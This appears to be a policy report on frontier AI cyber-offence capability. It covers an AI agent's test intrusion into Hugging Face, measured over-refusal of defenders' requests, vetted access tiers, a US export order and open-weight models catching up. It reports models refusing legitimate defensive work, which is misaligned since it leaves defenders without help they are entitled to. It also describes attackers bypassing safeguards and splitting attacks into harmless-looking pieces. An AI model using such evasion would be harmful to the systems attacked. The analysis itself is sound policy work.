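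Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened. Zero Energy was a carefully configured company network with one important protection turned off and a mistake in its router, while FrontierCyber tests whether a model can defeat individual products. A model may be able to take over a network because of how its parts fit together, even if it cannot break the strongest of them. Strong product defences evidently still gave some protection against GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which was faster than its predecessor on Zero Energy.

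### What there is left to withhold

Harness design still matters, but keeping harnesses from attackers is no longer realistic. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that attackers are using agent software "originally designed for red teaming" (authorised attacks that imitate a real adversary), combined with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers. *Microsoft links ISP intrusion to CyberStrikeAI console* (Daws, 2026), published the following week, reports that Microsoft linked a break-in at an internet provider to an AI-based penetration testing platform.

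The NCSC also found that these attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. This is compatible with its alarm about Zero Energy a week later, because the November warning was about what criminals do with models they can easily get, and the December warning was about what the strongest models can do in a test with their safeguards off. If open-weight models gain similar abilities, attackers already have the software to use those abilities.

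In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the American defence contractor Booz Allen argues that assessments should cover the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, because testing a model by itself understates the danger. The ARTEMIS results support this, but it does not follow that every part of the system is equally easy to control. The models in Zero Energy received a standard penetration-testing computer, whose tools anyone can download, and made whatever else they needed. Taking specialised tools away from such a model would probably slow it down more than stop it.

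Developers could also, in principle, limit how much computing a user spends on suspicious work, since AISI has found that models solve more difficult cyber tasks when evaluators let them use more computing. The falling price makes this limit less useful. A criminal who hopes for a large ransom could afford to spend $10,000, which at $168 a run would pay for about 59 attempts on a network like Zero Energy.

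The remaining limits are more basic, such as whether an agent can run code, which machines it can connect to and whether anybody is watching. An organisation can impose these on its own agents, and network boundaries also restrict an intruder's agent, whatever model it uses. Detection may be especially valuable. In a set of shorter tasks, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting vulnerabilities but scored almost the same on evasion (52% against 51%). This is one company's result on a small number of tasks, but it suggests that models' ability to break in has recently grown faster than their ability to avoid detection.

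AISI plans to test network boundaries more directly. The next version of Zero Energy will have two separate starting points, one outside the company's network and one with a foothold inside. If the models succeed only from inside, this will show that a well-configured boundary can stop even the strongest of them. If they also succeed from outside, organisations will have to rely more on detecting intruders in time, and developers on controlling who can use the models.

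## Do refusals stop attackers or defenders?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face used language models to detect the intruder and work out what it had done, but the safeguards of the first models it tried hindered the investigation. Critics of refusals often cite this case because safeguards hindered the victim, while OpenAI had reduced its own models' refusals for the test.

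### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model separates real warning signs from daily noise. Several of these signs together revealed the break-in, but the company was slow to act on them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools, including the SIEM, had raised alerts, but their severity was set too low. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the system failed to alert the on-call team. The intruder was active from 9 to 13 July, and about two thirds of its recorded actions took place over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

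The responders then had a log of more than 17,000 actions to analyse. At one minute per action, this would take one person more than 280 hours. The log was also confusing. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that it contained the agent's monologues and benchmark code that looked like malicious software.

Hugging Face wanted language model agents to reconstruct the sequence of events in an intrusion, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the commercial providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

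The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of using open-weight models to decode most of the intruder's disguised commands. The decoding mattered because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face estimates that its agents did in hours work that usually takes days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company.

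Hugging Face does not estimate how much time it lost to the refusals. The delay was probably short, because the company's business is hosting open-weight models and it knew how to run one. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, points out that most organisations could not have switched to such a model so quickly.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes stronger criticism from David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who said the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders can't have tools refuse to examine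 malicious code or have their accounts flagged during an incident. Because Delangue has a commercial reason to favour open models, the company's defence of safeguards is more credible than its criticism of them, though its account of the blocked requests is specific enough for the providers to dispute if it were wrong.

### 2,390 requests from a student competition

One incident can't show how often models refuse to help defenders. Campbell and colleagues tried to measure this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026), using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Teams of students in this competition protect working computer systems from professional attackers, so every request came from someone with permission to defend. The models refused 12.2% of them. The rates for different kinds of request were:

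| Requests | Refused |
| --- | --- |
| Containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Mentioning authorisation or a defensive role | 21.8% |
| Without such a mention | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
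| Log analysis | 0% |

The rates also differed by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

A person can reword a refused request, but an agent working alone may not. Campbell and colleagues worry that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done. Even a modest refusal rate makes a refusal likely over a long task. If a model had an independent 12.2% chance of refusing each step, an agent would complete ten steps without a refusal only about 27% of the time.

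Surprisingly, students who said they were authorised were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with abuse because attackers often make them falsely. When the researchers removed the claims and left the technical request unchanged, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because they say they reworded requests that a model had already refused, and a model sometimes answers a refused request when it is repeated.

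The comparisons also rest on small numbers of requests. The published rates imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack vocabulary and about 135 mentioned authorisation. Requests with both had the highest refusal rate in the study, at 50%, but there were only about ten of them.

A more basic problem is that the researchers counted refusals with a program that searched each answer for set phrases, including "potentially malicious". A helpful answer about removing a potentially malicious file would count as a refusal, which could inflate the rate for malware analysis in particular. In a check of 200 answers, the program labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%.

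The check doesn't quite support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are upper bounds. Judging by the figures, the program wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 answers it called refusals and missed five refusals among the other 100. It flagged a much smaller share of the full set, so at the same error rates the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out. The overall figure of 12.2% may therefore be about right, even if many individual labels are wrong.

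The differences between groups are correlations, so they don't prove that words such as "exploit" cause refusals. Students who use these words may be asking for riskier things. One student, for example, wanted to train a team with a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Some caution is reasonable with that request, even if the student is honest.

Campbell and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they trained simple programs to predict refusals. They scored them by how often they ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program told only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827, so the language models were evidently responding to much more than single words.

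All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models refuse today. The study is better evidence that a model can fail to help defenders because their legitimate work resembles an attack.

### Why the log requests got through

The zero for log analysis seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience, since its responders were analysing logs when the safeguards blocked them. Part of the explanation is that Campbell and colleagues' program assigned each request to the first category whose keywords it matched. Log analysis came last of eight, so it included only requests that matched none of the other seven. A request to search logs for malware would have counted as malware analysis, and one about logs from a breach as incident response.

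A student can ask how to search a log without pasting in its contents, but Hugging Face had to submit the intruder's commands, including working exploits. A safeguard that screens for attack code will find a lot of it in such a log, whatever the user's purpose.

Many of the blocks were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standards, since its published categories for Fable 5 treat this kind of work as benign. To ensure that such work gets through, a developer has to test its safeguards on logs from real attacks as well as list the work as benign.

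Even an article about an attack can trigger a model's safeguards. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused to proofread the article and handed it to a less capable model instead.

### Judging a request by what it contributes

Linder and colleagues, whose framework from February 2026 ignores the user's stated purpose, would ask what a model's answer could contribute to an attack and to defence. They rate each request on five dimensions:

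| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a low rating | Example of a high rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Checking code for unused parts | Finding targets and attacking them |
| Offensive risk | The harm if the user is an attacker | Suggesting tighter account permissions | Delaying a hospital's emergency power |
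| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer supplies | Running an antivirus scan | Devising an attack that escapes detection |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Encrypting a computer's system files | Setting up protection across an organisation |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Encrypting a computer's system files | Running an antivirus scan |

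Security experts developed these dimensions in rounds. They rated sample requests, looked for pairs that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, and added or refined dimensions to tell them apart. The result can separate some requests that older schemes treat alike. For example, standard catalogues of attack techniques put a request about making software start automatically on a Windows computer in the same class as one about doing so on Cisco network equipment. The experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more technically demanding and less common among honest users.

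Linder and colleagues also found that leading models can be inconsistent when they consider a request's stated purpose. They gave three models two requests to collect files that probably contained passwords and then delete the activity records. The requests differed only in their introductions, but all three models refused one and complied with the other.

A developer can turn the ratings into a policy with a few rules. The strictest of the paper's three example policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit. A model following it would refuse to review an organisation's domain name settings because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though the review contributes almost nothing to an attack. The two looser policies would allow the review. To use the framework, a developer has to decide how much defensive value to give up, because the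 framework can't determine how cautious the developer should be.

It would probably have favoured most of Hugging Face's requests. The experts rated the defensive benefit of searching a network log for signs of a break-in as "significant", and explaining commands that an intruder has already run usually adds little to a new attack. Recovering a working exploit from the log is a harder case, because someone could reuse the exploit.

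The framework is far from a working safeguard, because experts assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, while a developer would need software to rate every request. Linder and colleagues also rate each request separately, so an attacker could split an attack into pieces that each look harmless, as the espionage group did with Claude in 2025. They consider such a policy necessary but not sufficient, and want systems that can recognise patterns across requests.

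The five ratings also don't distinguish between writing a script for someone and running it. Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction, since some organisations may want to allow writing scripts but forbid running them. People who think tools matter more than topic would probably draw this distinction first.

### How current models draw the line

*CyberDualEval*, a November 2026 benchmark, tested whether ten recent models distinguish safe from risky help. It asked each model for an explanation, a proof of concept and an exploit for each of 430 tasks, or 1,290 requests per model. It counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky.

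The proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts rated each one by how much work someone would still have to do to turn it into an attack. A level 1 proof might only make a program crash, while a level 4 proof already causes the damage or needs only trivial changes. The researchers counted levels 1 and 2 as safe, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. The models refused proofs of concept at these rates:

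| Model | Safe proofs refused | Risky proofs refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

None of these models was good at separating the safe proofs from the risky ones, and Opus 4.8 refused the safe ones more often than the risky ones. The other two open-weight models, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, together refused only 15 of their 2,580 requests.

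The five strictest models also refused every request for an exploit, along with between 28% and 62% of all safe requests. GPT-6 Astra, at 28%, refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, so nearly all the safe requests it refused were for proofs. Opus 5.5, at 62%, must also have refused almost half of the requests for explanations, which are the most clearly defensive requests in the benchmark.

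Refusing safe proofs also harms defenders, who often need one to find out whether a flaw matters. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about refusals, Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent weakness may be impossible to reach in practice or depend on a rare configuration. A team that can't test for this may rush to fix a harmless flaw before a dangerous one.

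The line between safe and risky is partly a matter of opinion. In pairwise comparisons of their ratings, experts put a proof on the same side of the line in 82.4% of cases. Each model also had only one attempt at each request. An authorised penetration tester may need an exploit, so some refusals that count as correct would still obstruct honest work.

Almost all the closed models' refusals, 5,586 of 5,614, came from the provider's filters or from a switch to a less capable model. The models themselves declined in only 28 cases. Providers could therefore fix many of these mistaken refusals by adjusting their filters.

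Explaining the purpose of a request didn't reliably help defenders. On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers added a short introduction saying that the request was for education, defence, testing or benchmarking. Three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of the safe requests without an introduction, but with only 37.0% to 50.7% when one was added, depending on the purpose it gave. GPT-5.6 Terra became less likely to refuse risky requests. Campbell and colleagues' finding that claims of authorisation can backfire therefore seems to hold for at least one current model, while another is too willing to accept claims it can't check.

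A late refusal can waste a defender's time without keeping the result from an attacker. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, or pieces of text, before a refusal ended its work. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof or exploit in its files before the refusal. By contrast, 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate.

### What refusals cost attackers

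Attackers can switch to an open-weight model when another model refuses to help. The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* completed between 59% and 64% of the risky tasks with verifiable results. Those tasks involve known flaws, many with public exploits, so the models may do worse against well-protected systems. But many real attacks also rely on known flaws.

Bianco argues that defenders lose time to a "safety penalty" while "the adversary pays none of this penalty". The second claim is exaggerated. Researchers in Bianco's group at Cisco studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers mostly used closed models. They ran into refusals, but often got past them with little effort. Testers have also bypassed the safeguards on leading models.

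The logs are evidence that refusals fail to stop determined attackers. They are weaker evidence that refusals stop nobody, because someone who gives up after the first refusal leaves no record of an attack for researchers to find. A refusal is most likely to stop someone like a teenager who wants to break into a school's computers but wouldn't pay for a stolen account or learn to run a model at home. The Cisco researchers also found that novices struggled to get beyond building tools, so even a small obstacle might stop some of them. Nobody has measured how many people give up after a refusal, which is the biggest gap in the case for refusals.

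Refusals can also hinder skilled attackers. Bianco describes state-sponsored groups that, after developers banned them, moved to models on their own machines. The groups then had to provide the computing power and do without the strongest closed models, but the developers who had been watching them could no longer see what they were doing.

Defenders are doing the same. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies are combining several models and hosting open-weight ones themselves because of refusals. Bianco recommends that teams record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback. Asking the provider for an exception during an incident may take too long, and SANS advises that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." In July 2026, however, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal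 breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Depending on its terms, a ban could stop law-abiding companies from using these models as a fallback, while criminals kept the copies they had already downloaded.

The fallback works best for organisations that can afford the hardware and staff. A small hospital that relies on one commercial service will still lose time when it refuses a request, and Bianco's complaint is most convincing when applied to organisations like this.

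Refusals can also help developers detect misuse. An account that keeps rewording requests for blocked material stands out, even if some of its attempts succeed. The developer can then review its other activity, ban the account or warn the victims.

Incident responders can set off the same alarm, though, because they may submit thousands of pieces of attack code in an afternoon. If the developer suspends the account automatically, it could lock out the victim of a break-in while the intruder still has access. The developer could avoid many of these mistakes if it knew in advance which accounts belonged to security teams.

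## Can access be limited to legitimate defenders?

OpenAI started a trusted access programme in February 2026 to find out which accounts belong to security teams. According to *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company often can't tell from a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" whether the user means harm, so it checks who is asking.

### How the vetting works

Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid account. According to Biometric Update, they must also pass a government ID check, and OpenAI considers signals such as the health of their device. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps when signing in. The key works only with the genuine website, so a thief who tricks someone into typing a password on a fake page still can't get in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply or return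 to ordinary access.

Organisations go through a different process. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, verifies the business before OpenAI decides whether it is suitable. Approved users must make legal attestations and accept a policy against breaking into systems without permission or exceeding the permission they have.

To use the strongest models, organisations must also use single sign-on, which lets them control all their employees' logins in one place. By default, software can connect to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable security model, only from approved network addresses. A thief who copies a company's access key therefore can't use it from another network.

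Approval also takes effect only after an administrator turns on access for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, the user must then turn it on too. This keeps most of a company's everyday work under the standard safeguards.

OpenAI monitors approved accounts for misuse, but only where it can see what they do. It does not keep requests from customers with "zero data retention", and some other customers reach the models through another company's cloud service. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit the more permissive models in such cases. For GPT-6 Cyber, projects with zero data retention generally need a separate arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

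These limits can affect honest defenders who have good reasons for secrecy. The log of a break-in may contain working passwords, which is one reason Hugging Face was glad to analyse its own log in-house. A hospital or bank in the same position has to choose between keeping its data private and using the most helpful model.

### What a higher tier unlocks

In April 2026 OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered a smaller group GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer restrictions.

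OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access levels differed by May. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw. GPT-5.5 with ordinary access refused and offered safer help, such as a check for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but declined to attack a live server the user named. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for that attack and tested it on the practice server.

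The live request named a target but included no proof of who owned it. OpenAI can verify a user's identity much more easily than the user's permission to attack a given machine.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By the end of November, OpenAI described the tiers as follows:

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
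| Who can have it | Any customer | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Approved organisations |
| Intended work | Reviewing and repairing code | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |
| Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | No | Yes |
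| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | With separate approval |

In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%.

Blue made so little difference because it removes only the separate system that screens requests, and the model's own training still leads it to refuse. But the test consisted of requests that OpenAI intends for Red, so it provides little evidence about Blue's value for incident response or malware analysis. It also measured how often the models responded to a request, not how often their exploits worked.

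Red seems to change which requests a model refuses more than it changes the model's ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench under its standard limits, and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. The pattern was similar for the previous generation. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on reproducing known flaws and the general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

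Vetting users has a weakness, because ordinary customers already use a general model with much of the ability that Red unlocks. An attacker who gets past that model's safeguards needs no approval. Restricting the ability therefore requires strong safeguards on the general model as well as careful vetting for the specialised one.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, may be a bigger step. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. Most of this gain could come from the newer general model OpenAI built it on. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, not far above the 42.4% reported for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Red customers and plans to extend it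 to all Red customers.

### Access by invitation

Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

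Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's attempt to make its tools widely available to people who verify their identity. The two companies were responding to similar risks. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, but it also requires the company to vet many more people it doesn't know.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the new group includes power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and each must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

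Choosing partners in this way makes sense for software that many organisations share. If the maintainers of a widely used program repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including a small hospital with no access to the model. But the maintainers can't fix the hospital's weak passwords or search its network for an intruder. The hospital, or a company it hires, needs a capable model for that work.

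Anthropic recognises that Project Glasswing is too small. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced security capabilities, but Glasswing had about 200 members in June. Anthropic wanted to release models with similar abilities to everyone, but wrote in June that it lacked strong and precise enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, so did every other developer.

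### Stolen accounts and insiders

Each organisation that joins an access programme makes it more useful but also gives attackers more accounts to steal. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be about 40% with 50 members and about 87% with 200. The actual risk is unknown and varies between organisations, but the chance that at least one loses control of an account rises quickly with the number of members.

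Criminals already steal and resell ordinary access to AI models, and an account with fewer refusals is worth more to them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the security of a differential access programme depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. A developer with good security can therefore still lose control of access if a customer is careless.

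Hardware keys and approved networks protect well against stolen passwords. They help less if an attacker takes over a computer where the user has already signed in, because the requests then come from the user's own machine on an approved network. They don't stop insiders, because an employee of an approved company who decides to steal has a real identity, a valid key and a job that explains the requests.

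Attestations may deter some insiders, since they create a record that prosecutors or the employer could use. To stop an insider during an attack, somebody has to notice that the target is outside the company's authorised scope. OpenAI can look for signs of this in the requests, but the employer knows better which systems its staff should be testing.

When a developer discovers that an account has been stolen, it can close the account to stop further misuse. But thieves who copy the model's parameters can run the model on their own machines indefinitely, so protecting the parameters matters even more than protecting accounts.

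### Defenders left outside

Companies with large security departments can pass these checks more easily than small ones. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that these large companies often depend on open-source software whose maintainers have much less money. If attackers use AI to search that software before its maintainers can, vetting customers protects the large companies when the maintainers need protection more.

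The developers have tried to reduce this problem. By April, OpenAI had provided free security scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects. It now offers $1 billion in credits for its Daybreak products, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The credits help with cost, which is one obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. But applying does not guarantee funding or access to any model.

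Independent researchers can't buy access to Red, which accepts only organisations. A self-employed penetration tester can apply for Blue, but OpenAI built it for work other than penetration testing. OpenAI reserves ordinary Daybreak access for a company's internal security work, so a small consultancy that wants to offer it as a service to customers needs to go through a separate partner programme.

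Blue membership also does not relax the safeguards on the newest general models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened test network in all twelve attempts, refuses Blue members as often as any other customer. Incident responders with Blue access get fewer refusals only when they use an approved model such as GPT-6 Sol.

Security vendors may extend access to some organisations that can't get it themselves. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks put its models into their products and managed services. A clinic could then benefit without applying to OpenAI or employing a security team, provided it can afford the vendor. The vendor would still decide which functions to offer.

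Defenders abroad face more uncertainty. Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, but that leaves out most of the world. Yubico, which makes security keys, says in its announcement *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI is also tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. This may keep out some hostile groups, but it could also shut out a hospital in the same country that has to defend itself against criminals.

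### Who decides who counts as a defender

In April, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. An identity check comes close to meeting that standard. But OpenAI also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judging whose work matters. Reasonable reviewers could disagree, and the company's commercial interests could influence their decisions.

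Anthropic's selection is harder for outsiders to assess. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members. Withholding the names may protect members from account theft, but it also makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic overlooked a sector or favoured its own customers.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the US government to take a leading role in shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers, an approach they call "differential access". They argue that developers have limited knowledge of national security threats, while the government has classified intelligence and knows which systems its most important work depends on.

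Under one proposal, a task force from several agencies would identify the federal networks and critical infrastructure that would benefit most from access. The government would then negotiate agreements with developers covering current and future models, including cheaper ones. It would use the models to repair government-owned software, which Glasswing does not cover, and try automated penetration testing on federal networks before offering it more widely.

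This proposal is strongest where it goes beyond handing out access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want national laboratories, developers and operators to build tools that recommend other protections when a hospital or utility can't practically install an update. The proposal does less for foreign defenders because they prioritize American agencies, their contractors and American infrastructure.

### The US order of June 2026

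On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a much cruder limit, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports the law firm cites, a US company had told officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to unrestricted cybersecurity abilities.

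The order was meant to keep the technology from foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not block only them at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American defenders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it could again provide the model to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* says the order ended on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

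The government's concern was reasonable, because a model that ordinary customers can use is only as restricted as its safeguards make it. But Anthropic said in a statement carried by LBC that the same standard would essentially stop every developer from releasing new models. Testers have found ways around the safeguards of other leading models too, so a ban on models with known bypasses would probably leave very few on the market.

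The legal basis was also uncertain. The department had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no code or technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order, so defenders who lost access could not read the reasons for it.

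Officials have also influenced access by request rather than by order. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer announced it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told the government who they were. The developer described this as a short-term step. Government involvement can add knowledge of threats that companies lack, but the events of June suggest it won't necessarily make the choice of defenders more open or predictable.

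### How long the lead lasts

All these programmes lose much of their purpose once anyone can download a model with similar abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that takes by comparing the release date of a new open-weight model with those of closed models that performed about as well.

On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, the open-weight GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small company, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. From these results and similar comparisons for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI estimated open models' lag behind closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

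The shorter figure has better evidence behind it, since AISI has many short tasks but only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the security skills. More importantly, AISI matched the open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances it had seen. The estimate shows how quickly open models caught up with an earlier frontier, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether they will match the later advances.

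A test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a first indication. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in July, shortly before Moonshot planned to release its parameters. The results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
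| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average progress on The Last Ones (32 steps) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's code (41 browser flaws) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind by these measures. It produced no complete exploits for the browser flaws in 41 attempts, although its true success rate could still be around 7%. It did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Kimi K3 therefore lagged by about three months in taking over a small, weakly defended network at least occasionally, and by longer in carrying out reliable attacks or developing difficult exploits.

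Open models also offer attackers more than the lag in ability suggests. CAISI and AISI tested the US models with their safeguards turned off, but customers get them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. A criminal who can't get past the safeguards on a stronger model may already find the weaker model more useful.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro may also be cheaper for attackers than Opus. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

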